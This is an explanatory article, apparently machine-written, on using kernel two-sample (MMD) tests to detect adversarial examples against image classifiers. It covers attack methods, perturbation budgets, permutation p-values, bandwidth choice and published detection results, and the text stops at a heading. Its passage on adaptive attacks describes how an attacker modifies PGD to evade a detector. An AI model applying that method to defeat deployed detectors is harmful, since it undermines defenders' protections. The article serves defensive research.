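# Statistical two-sample tests for telling adversarial from clean inputs

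## The question a two-sample test answers about a batch of inputs

A two-sample test takes two sets of observations and decides whether both come from the same probability distribution. When the test is used to detect attacks on an image classifier, the first set holds clean images that the operator trusts, and the second holds newly arrived images, some of which an attacker may have altered. If the test finds a difference between the sets, the operator has reason to suspect an attack. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan et al., 2017) applies a test from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt et al., 2012) to manipulated inputs.

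### Adversarial examples and the attacks that make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A clean input is one that nobody has manipulated. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the standard illustration, in which adding a faint, noise-like pattern to a photograph changed the label it received from GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising objects. The pattern moved each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows a case made by the same method, with a clean picture of a panda, the pattern, and their sum, which the network classifies as a gibbon.

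The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may change each pixel. An 8-bit image stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8 brightness steps per pixel in each colour channel, about 3% of the full range. Recent detection work uses budgets of this order. For example, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) use budgets from 8/255 down to 1/255 in *USAD*. Early work often allowed larger changes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, or roughly 64 steps, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. They justified this budget by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and that people can still read them after the change. A reader comparing detection results should look at ε first, since a change of 64 steps is much easier to detect than a change of 4.

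Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes work because they add up. If a classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight raises the score by ε times the number of values times the average size of a weight. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.1, each value adds about 0.003 on average, and the score rises by almost 10.

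Attacks differ in how they search for the change and in what they count as small. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list three common measures: the largest change to any pixel (L∞, the distance that ε limits in the examples above), the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images (L2), and the number of pixels changed (L0). Five attacks recur in the literature on detection:

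- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the classifier's loss on the correct label, so that each pixel moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps of the same kind, staying within the budget throughout.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, tries to change few pixels.
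- The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradient descent to find the smallest change, usually in L2, that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong label.
- AutoAttack runs four different attacks, and researchers use it widely to measure how robust a classifier is.

FGSM is the weakest test of a detector on this list in one respect: it can change an input more than is needed to fool the classifier. Its designers wanted speed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which presents Carlini and Wagner's own attack, warns that FGSM is not meant to produce the smallest possible change. A detector that catches FGSM may therefore be responding to the excess change.

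### The test and its two errors

Let P be the distribution of clean inputs and Q the distribution of the inputs now arriving. The defender holds a reference set of n trusted clean inputs, drawn from P, and a query batch of m new inputs, drawn from Q. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that P = Q. The alternative is that P ≠ Q. If a share η of the incoming inputs is adversarial and the rest are ordinary clean inputs, then

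Q = (1 − η)P + ηA,

where A is the distribution of the adversarial examples. Subtracting P from both sides gives Q − P = η(A − P), so the difference that the test has to find shrinks in proportion to the adversarial fraction.

The defender computes one number from the two sets, called the test statistic, which tends to be larger when the sets differ more. The usual choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from average similarities within and between the sets. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the defender rejects H₀ and flags the batch.

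The test can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or Type I error, occurs when it flags a clean batch. A miss, or Type II error, occurs when P and Q differ but the test does not flag the batch. The significance level α is the highest false-alarm rate the defender will accept. The defender fixes it in advance, typically at 0.05 or 0.01, and uses it to set the threshold. The power of the test is the probability that it flags a batch when P and Q differ, which is one minus the probability of a miss. (Gretton and colleagues define power as the probability of a miss, evidently by mistake.) For a given test and batch size, lowering α usually reduces its power.

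Many tests report their result as a p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if H₀ is true. The defender flags the batch when the p-value is at or below α. The probability that a batch is clean also depends on how common attacks are, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 3% chance that the batch is clean. Suppose that one batch in 1,000 contains an attack, and that the test flags every attacked batch and 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 batches, the defender will see about 51 alarms, of which one will be real.

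The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) defines a test as outputting 1 when it rejects H₀ and 0 when there is insufficient evidence to reject it. An output of 0 is consistent with a clean batch or with a batch too small for the test to detect the adversarial inputs in it.

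### What consistency promises

A test is consistent if, for any fixed α and any fixed P ≠ Q, its power (the probability that it detects the difference) tends to 1 as the samples grow. Gretton and colleagues proved that their MMD tests are consistent when the kernel (a similarity function) is rich enough that the MMD is zero only when P = Q. Newer variants have the same guarantee, including the one in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025).

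In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found that the power of two-sample tests rose with sample size. They used FGSM to alter 10%, 50% or all of the images in samples from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and ran the tests on the classifier's output probabilities. Across all these conditions, the tests detected the change in 13% of trials with 10 images, 43% with 100, 83% with 1,000 and 90% with 10,000.

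Consistency is useful to a defender only if adversarial and clean inputs have different distributions. Grosse and colleagues argued that they must. If adversarial examples followed the distribution on which the classifier trained, the classifier would label them correctly, but by definition it mislabels them. The argument is sound, at least if the true label depends only on the image. For example, the CIFAR-10 classifier in Carlini and Wagner's experiments has an accuracy of 91.5%, so the set of images it mislabels has probability of about 0.085 under P. That set has probability 1 under a distribution of successful adversarial examples, so the two distributions must differ.

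But the defender cannot use that difference, because knowing which images the classifier gets wrong requires the true labels, and a provider receiving queries doesn't have them. The test has to find some other trace of the attack, in the pixels or in the classifier's internal activations, and the argument doesn't establish how large that trace will be. In some later experiments, the MMD test failed to tell clean from adversarial data. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that the two kinds of data do come from different distributions. They attributed the earlier negative results to the kernel, a neglect of power, and the assumption that adversarial inputs are independent of one another.

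Gretton and colleagues also show that, at a fixed sample size, no test can guarantee high power against every possible difference, whatever the kernel. Suppose the batch size is m = 50, and Q picks uniformly at random from a pool of 2,500 images drawn from P. Q differs from P because it can produce only those 2,500 images. Yet about three times in five, a batch of 50 from Q contains no repeats and looks exactly like 50 fresh draws from P. Enlarging the pool makes repeats arbitrarily rare. Although a large enough batch is sufficient for any fixed difference, no single batch size works for all of them. A claim that a test "detects adversarial examples" therefore means little without the attack, the budget, the batch size and the adversarial fraction.

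### Three questions about one batch

A two-sample test checks whether a batch of images differs from clean data. It doesn't establish whether the batch contains an attack or which of its images are adversarial.

A batch can differ from the reference set without any attacker. Rabanser and colleagues tested MNIST's own split into training and test images, which everyone had assumed was random, and detected a shift. Many of the most atypical images were sixes. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, while those in the test images are more open and centred, and a separate test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shift is real but does not harm the classifier. In another experiment, they split photographs of objects by viewing angle, so that the two samples showed each object from opposite sides. The test again detected a shift, and the classifier's accuracy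 did not suffer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their detector, though built specifically for adversarial examples, formally tests whether two distributions are equal, so a harmless change in the quantities it measures can also set it off. An operator whose users start taking photographs in winter light is likely to get alarms unless the reference set includes winter images.

Conversely, a batch can contain an attack without raising an alarm. If one image in fifty is adversarial, η = 0.02, and by the equation above, Q differs from P by a fiftieth of the difference between A and P. The test can miss a difference this small, and the attack then succeeds against anyone who relies on that image's label.

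The test can't identify which images are adversarial, because it compares whole samples and a single image is too little to estimate a distribution from. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged this, likening the test to an intrusion detection system that reveals malicious activity without identifying the specific intrusion. They proposed a separate mechanism for labelling individual inputs.

### Who would run the test, and against whom

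Zhou and colleagues mainly have the provider of a classifier in mind as the user. The provider keeps a reference set, collects incoming queries in a queue, and runs the test each time a window fills, or continuously over a sliding window. After an alarm, it can slow down the source of the queries, switch on a defence that takes more computation, or have a person inspect the traffic. Because the provider owns the model, it can run the test on the classifier's internal activations, which an outsider who sees only labels cannot access, as well as on the raw images. A window of 50 queries from the whole service fills quickly but may dilute one attacker's five images among 45 clean ones. A separate window for each account would dilute them less but take longer to fill.

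The other use is vetting training data. A team that acquires data from third parties can compare each delivery with data it trusts before training on it, in case someone has manipulated whole batches. The test's power depends on sample size, so it helps that batches can be large and time is less pressing. Harmless differences are a bigger concern, though, because data from a new supplier will usually differ from the old supplier's in some way.

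In either setting, the value of a detection rate depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier and does not know that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector, including its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but lacks the trained detector and the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector, craft adversarial examples that evade it, and hope that they also evade the real one.

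An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector it must pass. The attacker usually changes the loss function so that the attack searches for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. For a batch test, Zhou and colleagues modify PGD so that it raises the classifier's error while lowering the test statistic. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice of loss often makes a detector look much more robust than it is. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust unless the attacker has tried hard.

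Carlini and Wagner's procedure first tests a detector with a strong attack that ignores it. If the detector misses that attack, testing can stop, because better-informed attackers can use the same attack. Otherwise, the next test is an adaptive attack by an attacker with perfect knowledge. If this fails, an attacker with less knowledge will fail too. The limited-knowledge case therefore matters only when the detector stops the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one. By this standard, a detection rate against ordinary FGSM, PGD or even AutoAttack measures performance against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, however strong the attack is against the classifier.

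## Computing the maximum mean discrepancy and its p-value

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are. The most popular one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / ν²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance between the inputs and ν, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical inputs score 1. Inputs one bandwidth apart score 0.37, and inputs three bandwidths apart score about 0.0001.

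If two samples come from the same distribution, an input should on average be as similar to members of the other sample as to other members of its own. If they come from different distributions, similarity within the samples should be higher than similarity between them. The squared MMD measures the gap:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

Here E denotes an average over random draws, x and x′ are independent draws from the clean distribution P, and y and y′ are independent draws from the distribution Q of incoming inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² lies between 0 and 2.

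### Why the formula is a distance

Kernels of this kind are inner products. For each one there is a map φ that sends every input to a point in a space, usually one with infinitely many dimensions, such that k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩. The space is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Averaging φ(x) over all draws from P gives a single point, μ_P, which is the mean embedding of P. The squared distance between the mean embeddings of P and Q is

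‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩.

The inner product of two averages is the average of the pairwise inner products, so the three terms on the right are the three average similarities in the formula for MMD². Gretton and colleagues derive the result this way. It lets us compute MMD² from the kernel values without computing φ.

The name comes from an equivalent definition of the MMD as the largest difference between a function's mean under P and its mean under Q, over all functions in the space with norm at most 1. Gretton and colleagues call the function that achieves this maximum the witness function. Its value at a point t is proportional to the average similarity of t to draws from P minus its average similarity to draws from Q.

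The difference between P and Q is proportional to the adversarial fraction η, and so is the difference between their mean embeddings. Therefore MMD²(P, Q) = η² MMD²(P, A), where A is the distribution of the adversarial examples. A batch that is one-tenth adversarial has a hundredth of the squared discrepancy of a fully adversarial one.

The consistency of the MMD test depends on a characteristic kernel, which is one that gives different distributions different mean embeddings. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, describe the mean embedding as preserving all information about the distribution under mild conditions. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. The kernel k(x, y) = xy on the number line is not, because its mean embedding depends only on the mean, so the uniform distributions on {−1, 1} and {−3, 3} have an MMD of zero.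 A polynomial kernel of degree two also captures the variance but, as Gretton and colleagues point out, cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance and differ in tail weight.

Energy distance, another common two-sample statistic, has the same form as the squared maximum mean discrepancy, but with distances in place of similarities and the signs reversed. It is twice the average distance between the samples minus the average distance within each sample, as in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021).

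### Estimating MMD from two samples

The defender has samples, so averages over the samples replace averages over the distributions. For n reference inputs xᵢ and m queries yⱼ, the unbiased estimate is

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the estimate in this form and notes that it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate. An unbiased estimate equals the true MMD² on average over repeated samples. When P = Q, the true value is zero, so some estimates must be negative.

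A small example shows the arithmetic. Let the reference set be {0, 1, 2, 3}, let the query batch be {4, 5, 6, 7}, and let the kernel be exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two points, so that ν = 2. The eight points form 28 pairs:

| Distance | Similarity | Pairs within reference | Pairs within query | Pairs between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7788 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3679 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
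| 3 | 0.1054 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.0183 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.0019 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.0000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The six similarities within the reference set add up to 3.178, an average of 0.530. The query batch has the same spacing and therefore the same average. The 16 similarities between the sets add up to 1.910, an average of 0.119. The estimate is

0.530 + 0.530 − 2 × 0.119 ≈ 0.82.

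The witness function for these samples is positive below 3.5 and negative above it. At 0, the average similarity to the reference set is 0.563, and the average similarity to the query batch is 0.005. At 3, next to the boundary, the two averages are 0.563 and 0.318.

A biased estimate also exists, which includes each input's similarity to itself (always 1 for a Gaussian kernel) and divides by n² and m² instead of n(n − 1) and m(m − 1). It is never negative, and in the example it equals 1.06. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) describes the unbiased version as generally preferred. When n = m, both estimates give the same p-value in a permutation test. The total similarity over all pairs is the same however the inputs are divided, so both estimates rise exactly when the similarity between the two groups falls, and they rank the possible divisions in the same order.

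The size of the estimate has no meaning by itself. Multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant, so a larger value may reflect nothing more than a change of units, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out. An MMD² of 0.02 is informative only when compared with the values that clean batches produce under the same kernel.

### Choosing the bandwidth

Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) describe the two extremes of ν in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*. As ν approaches 0, each input becomes similar only to itself, and as ν grows without limit, the similarity of every pair approaches 1. In both limits the kernel values carry no information about the data, and the unbiased estimate goes to zero.

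Short of the limits, the bandwidth decides which differences count. With a very small ν, only near-duplicates contribute to the averages. With a very large ν, k(x, y) is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/ν², and substituting this into the formula gives

MMD² ≈ 2 ‖mean of P − mean of Q‖² / ν².

The test then compares little more than the average input in each sample, so an attack that changed the spread of the images but not their average would be very hard to detect.

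The median heuristic, the standard compromise, sets the bandwidth from the median distance between all pairs in the pooled reference set and query batch. Papers use different constants. Garreau and colleagues take the median squared distance, H, and set ν = √(H/2), while noting that others use √H. Gretton and colleagues set the kernel width σ to the median distance, which corresponds to ν = √(2H) if the kernel has 2σ² in its denominator. In the eight-point example H = 9, so the three versions divide d² by 4.5, 9 and 18, giving estimates of 0.85, 0.92 and 0.79. Anyone reproducing a published test therefore needs to check the kernel's formula, because the term "median heuristic" does not determine the constant.

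The heuristic has limited theoretical support. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) estimates that in high dimensions the median squared distance is about twice the variance of the data summed over all coordinates. That value is at the edge of the range its theorems cover, and the paper calls the heuristic a reasonable default. Gretton and colleagues also treat it as a heuristic and leave the choice of the best bandwidth as an open problem.

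The heuristic has a weakness with adversarial examples because its bandwidth depends mostly on how much the images differ from one another and hardly at all on the attack. With 1,000 reference images and 50 queries, 91% of the pairs consist of two reference images. Suppose that each image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and that two unrelated images typically differ by 0.3 in each value. Their distance is then about 17. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves an image by only 1.7, and with ν = √(H/2) the altered image has a similarity of 0.98 to the original. The averages can still shift if many of these small changes are in a consistent direction. Later work replaces the fixed bandwidth with a kernel trained to separate the two kinds of input.

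Gretton and colleagues warn that using the query batch to set the bandwidth could change the statistic's large-sample distribution, although in their experiments a bandwidth from a small set-aside subset gave indistinguishable results. A permutation test avoids this problem, because the median over the pooled sample is the same however the inputs are divided into two groups. A bandwidth chosen to maximize the observed difference does depend on the division, so the defender must choose it on separate data or repeat the choice in every shuffle.

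### From the statistic to a p-value

The defender needs a threshold that clean batches exceed at most a fraction α of the time. Gretton and colleagues prove one that holds for every distribution. For equal samples of size m and a Gaussian kernel, their test flags the batch when the biased estimate of MMD (the square root of the biased estimate of MMD²) reaches

√(2/m) · (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))).

At α = 0.05, squaring this gives a threshold for MMD² of about 23.8/m. Since MMD² cannot exceed 2, a test with fewer than 12 inputs in each sample can never reject the null hypothesis.

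A threshold that must cover the worst case is too high for most data. Gretton and colleagues compared gene-activity measurements from healthy and cancerous tissue, with 25 samples of each and 12,600 measurements per sample. Both of their tests with worst-case thresholds missed the difference every time, while a test whose threshold came from resampling the pooled data missed it 1% of the time. In recordings of brain activity with samples of 4,000, the better of the two worst-case tests missed 38% of the differences, and the resampling test missed none.

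A permutation test sets the threshold from the data at hand. If the query batch is clean and all the inputs are independent, then the labels "reference" and "query" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the pooled inputs into groups of n and m was equally likely. The defender can therefore compare the observed statistic with those from other divisions:

1. Pool the n reference inputs and the m queries, and compute the kernel for every pair.
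2. Compute the statistic for the observed division. Call it T.
3. Shuffle the pooled inputs at random, treat the first n as the reference set and the other m as the query batch, and recompute the statistic from the stored kernel values.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are R shuffles, and count the number b whose statistic is at least T. Ties count.
5. Compute p = (1 + b)/(R + 1).
6. Flag the batch if p ≤ α.

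The procedure's guarantee holds for distributions of any shape and at any sample size. But it assumes that clean inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and this assumption can fail in a stream of real queries.

### Why the formula adds one

Many programs compute the p-value as b/R, where R is the number of shuffles and b is the number whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this usually raises the false-alarm rate above α. For a continuous statistic, if the shuffled values behave like fresh draws under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to R. The probability that b/R ≤ α is then (⌊Rα⌋ + 1)/(R + 1), where ⌊Rα⌋ is Rα rounded down. With 100 shuffles, the false-alarm rate is 5.9% at α = 5% and 2.0% at α = 1%.

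The error matters most to a defender who runs many tests and wants a very low false-alarm rate. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with no real differences, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. About 30 will have b = 0 and so an apparent p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can remove. A service that tested 30,000 clean windows of queries this way would also get about 30 false alarms, however strict its α. Adding one to both b and R treats the observed division as one of the possible shuffles, so the smallest p-value becomes 1/(R + 1).

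Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, argue that Phipson and Smyth's proof is incomplete because random shuffles of one dataset are not independent draws from the null distribution. They prove that the false-alarm rate is still at most α when the observed division is counted, whether or not the same shuffle can occur twice. The proof requires the permitted shuffles to form a mathematical group, meaning that undoing a shuffle, or performing two in a row, gives another permitted shuffle. The full set of shuffles meets this condition, but the set of "balanced" shuffles, which put half of each original sample into each new group, does not. They cite earlier work showing that balanced shuffles produce too many false alarms.

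The number of shuffles determines both the smallest possible p-value and the precision of the estimate. Rejecting at 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, and rejecting at 0.01 takes at least 99. If the p-value over all possible divisions is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.015 with 200 shuffles and about 0.007 with 1,000. A batch near the threshold can therefore be flagged on one run and not on the next. Fixing the random seed makes the decision reproducible but doesn't make the estimate more precise.

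### The eight-point example, continued

Eight points can form two labelled groups of four in 70 ways, few enough to check them all. The observed division, {0, 1, 2, 3} against {4, 5, 6, 7}, gives 0.82, and exchanging the two groups gives the same value. The next highest value is 0.46, which four divisions share: {1, 2, 3, 4} against {0, 5, 6, 7}, {3, 4, 5, 6} against {0, 1, 2, 7}, and the same two with their groups exchanged. Dividing the points alternately, {0, 2, 4, 6} against {1, 3, 5, 7}, gives −0.37.

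Of the 69 divisions other than the observed one, only the mirror image reaches 0.82, so b = 1, R = 69 and

p = (1 + 1)/(69 + 1) = 2/70 ≈ 0.029.

The test rejects at α = 0.05 but not at 0.01. The mirror image has exactly the same statistic, but a program that adds the terms in a different order may get a value that differs in the last decimal place because of rounding, and so fail to count the tie. Treating values within a tiny tolerance as equal prevents this.

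The p-value in this example is 2/70 for every kernel whose similarity falls steadily with distance. Setting ν = 100 reduces the estimate from 0.82 to 0.003, but it reduces the other 69 values too, and the observed division still ties for the largest value with the same division with its two samples swapped. Bandwidth affects the p-value only when the samples overlap enough for different kernels to rank the divisions differently, as samples of images do.

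With three points on each side, there are only 20 ways to divide the points. Swapping the two groups gives the same discrepancy, so at least two divisions tie for the largest value, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. A test that checks every division therefore can't reject at 0.05, however far apart the groups are. (If the observed division is the most extreme, a test with 19 random shuffles would miss both it and its swapped version about 13% of the time and give p = 0.05, but only because of chance in the shuffling.) Rejecting at 0.01 requires at least five points on each side, where the minimum is 2/252, or about 0.008.

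Unequal samples do not have this mirror image, because swapping the groups changes their sizes. Adding a fourth reference point to the three-point case gives 35 divisions and a minimum p-value of 1/35, about 0.029. A defender with few queries can therefore lower the minimum by adding reference inputs. The minimum is rarely a concern in practice, because 1,000 reference inputs and 50 queries have about 10⁸⁶ possible divisions. The unbiased formula fails for a batch of one, because it divides by m(m − 1), which is zero when m = 1.

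### The cost of the test

A pooled sample of N = n + m inputs has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the kernel is evaluated once for each. The example takes 28 evaluations, and a test with 1,000 reference inputs and 50 queries takes 550,725. Doubling both sample sizes roughly quadruples the number of evaluations.

Shuffling requires no further kernel evaluations, since it changes only which stored values count as "within" and which as "between". *Bellman Contraction under MMD* writes the biased statistic as ℓᵀKℓ, where K is the table of all kernel values and ℓ is a list of weights, 1/n for each reference input and −1/m for each query. A shuffle rearranges ℓ and leaves K unchanged. In the larger example, each shuffle still involves summing about 1.1 million entries of K, or 1.1 billion over 1,000 shuffles. By comparison, computing the distances takes about 1.7 billion subtractions when each input has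 3,072 values.

A defender who reuses the reference set can avoid repeating most of the kernel evaluations. Of the 550,725 pairs, 499,500 are within the reference set and stay the same from one batch to the next, so each new batch of 50 needs only 51,225 evaluations. This works only if the defender fixes the bandwidth in advance, for example from clean data. If the defender instead sets the bandwidth from each batch's own median, the stored distances can be kept, but the similarities must be recomputed from them.

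Two other methods require even less computation. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) notes that users typically run between 100 and 1,000 shuffles, and that 200 shuffles require computing the statistic 201 times. It modifies the statistic so that, for large samples, its distribution on clean data approaches a standard normal distribution, which gives the threshold directly. The test is hundreds of times faster but, according to the paper, loses power by a factor of about √2.

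Gretton and colleagues' linear-time estimate uses only a small share of the pairs. For samples of equal size, it takes two reference inputs and two queries at a time, computes

k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁),

and averages the results over successive groups of four. Its cost grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but it is much noisier. On the eight-point example it needs 8 kernel evaluations and gives 1.45 when the points are in ascending order. With the reference set in the order 0, 3, 1, 2 and the query batch in the order 4, 7, 5, 6, it gives 0.44. In three of their four cost comparisons, Gretton and colleagues found that the linear-time test reached a given miss rate with less computation, though it needed far more data to do so. They recommend it when data are plentiful and the full estimate when they are scarce. A defender with a batch of 50 queries is in the second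 position.

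## Testing raw inputs with a fixed kernel

The simplest way to use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test against adversarial examples is to run it on the raw inputs with a Gaussian kernel that isn't tuned to the task. The defender needs no access to the classifier and can test a batch before passing it to the classifier. Two papers tried this in 2017 and reached opposite conclusions. Grosse and colleagues found that 50 adversarial examples were usually enough for the test to detect them. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack and found that the test failed to detect it even with 10,000 examples.

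### How many adversarial examples set off the test

Grosse and colleagues used MNIST's handwritten digits and two other datasets. DREBIN is a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious, and MicroRNA is a set of 3,966 serum samples, of which 1,280 come from breast cancer patients. They reduced each app to 955 yes-or-no features and each serum sample to five measurements. They ran FGSM, JSMA and two other attacks. The attack on support vector machines (SVMs) pushes an input straight across the boundary that a linear classifier draws between classes. The attack on decision trees changes the few features that send an input down a different branch.

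For each batch size, they drew equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs at random, computed the biased estimate of the MMD, and set the threshold for α = 0.05 by resampling the data 10,000 times. They repeated the whole test 200 times. On clean data, about 95% of the tests accepted the null hypothesis at every batch size, as intended. They counted an attack as "confidently detected" only if all 200 tests rejected the null hypothesis.

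The table gives the smallest batch that met this standard, with the size of the change in brackets.

| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 (ε = 0.275) | 100 (16 pixels) | 10 (ε = 0.25) | not detected (1 pixel) |
| DREBIN | 50 (ε = 0.6) | 50 (2 features) | 10 (ε = 0.25) | 50 (2 features) |
| MicroRNA | 50 (ε = 0.6) | 10 (3 features) | not run | 50 (1 feature) |

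Requiring rejection in all 200 repeats is a strict standard. If the repeats are independent, meeting it implies a power of at least 98.5%, with 95% confidence. A test with a batch size of 100 in the table may therefore still have rejected most of the time at 50.

On the other hand, the changes are large. On MNIST, ε = 0.275 is about 70 of the 255 brightness steps, almost nine times the limit of 8/255 common in recent work. JSMA alters only 16 of the 784 pixels, but it can turn a black pixel white. On MicroRNA, it alters three of the five measurements. The FGSM and SVM results on DREBIN mean little, because both attacks produce fractional values for features that can only be 0 or 1. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs are easy to spot, and checking for fractions would catch all of them without a statistical test. The other two DREBIN results are more impressive, since the test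 needed just 50 apps to detect changes to about two features in 955.

They concluded that larger perturbations are easier to detect, and that attacks are harder to detect when they change few features or change them only slightly. The SVM attack on MNIST doesn't quite fit this pattern, because detecting it took a fifth as many images as detecting FGSM, at a slightly smaller ε. This is probably because a linear classifier applies the same weights to every image, so the attack shifts all the images it moves from one class to another in the same direction, and the shift remains when the images are averaged. FGSM on a neural network computes a new direction for each image.

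### Sorting the batch by class

A collection of digits mixes ten different kinds of image, and this variety can hide a small change. Grosse and colleagues therefore also ran the test on one class at a time. They grouped the adversarial examples in two ways, by the class of the original image and by the wrong class the classifier assigned.

Grouping by the assigned class generally worked better than grouping by the original class. On MNIST, it cut the batch size needed to detect JSMA from 100 to 50 and made the decision-tree attack detectable at 50. Grouping by the original class left JSMA at 100 and still missed the decision-tree attack. For FGSM on MNIST, however, the paper's plot of acceptance rates shows the original class working better, contrary to the general conclusion in its text.

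A test can miss a one-pixel change in a mixed batch but find it in a sorted one, probably because the sorted test detects the misclassification rather than the changed pixel. Suppose an attack makes the tree label sevens as ones. The altered images still look like sevens, so a group of them differs plainly from a group of real images of ones, however small the alteration.

A classifier's ordinary mistakes have the same effect. The decision tree in these experiments labelled only 67.4% of MNIST correctly, so about a third of the clean images would also land in the wrong group. A defender who sorts queries by predicted class should therefore sort the reference set by the same classifier's predictions rather than by true labels, or the test will flag clean batches. A provider can't sort queries by original class because it lacks their true labels.

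The saving in batch size is also smaller than it looks, because with ten equally common classes the provider has to collect about 500 queries to get 50 in each. Sorting helps most against an attacker whose queries all go to one class.

### Distances for attacks and for harmless changes

Before running any tests, Grosse and colleagues measured how far various changes move MNIST images from the training data. They used two statistics, MMD and energy distance, and averaged each over random samples of 1,000 images. For comparison, they measured the distance between unmodified test images and the training images. They also mirrored, subsampled and blurred test images. None of these changes involves attacking a classifier, but they note that blurred images resemble the output of one earlier attack.

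| Change | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean test images) | 130.85 | 0.105 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 157.90 | 0.281 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 213.97 | 0.603 |
| JSMA, about 20 pixels | 137.63 | 0.140 |
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel | 130.71 | 0.100 |
| SVM attack, ε = 0.25 | 186.32 | 0.524 |
| Mirroring | 135.0 | 0.306 |
| Subsampling | 102.7 | 2.159 |
| Gaussian blur | 128.52 | 1.021 |

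A large energy distance does not necessarily indicate an attack. Blurring moved the images further than any of the attacks did, and subsampling moved them more than three times as far as the strongest FGSM attack. Even mirroring had a greater effect than FGSM with ε = 0.07. Any threshold on this statistic that flags the FGSM batches will also flag the blurred ones.

The MMD column is harder to interpret. With an ordinary Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD cannot exceed 2, so values above 100 imply some rescaling that the paper does not explain. Blurred and subsampled images also come out closer to the training data than clean test images do, which is strange for a distance between distributions. One possibility is that the two columns have the wrong labels. In that case the paper's text would be wrong about blur, because it describes blur as significantly increasing only the energy distance.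 (The column on the right would not be an ordinary squared MMD either, since 2.159 is also above 2.)

In the column labelled MMD, subsampling shifts the value by 28, compared with 27 for the weaker FGSM attack, 7 for JSMA and almost nothing for the decision-tree attack. Under either reading, a defender who tests raw images needs a reference set with the same mix of cameras, compression and resizing as the queries. Otherwise the test is likely to respond to those differences first.

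### A stronger attack goes undetected

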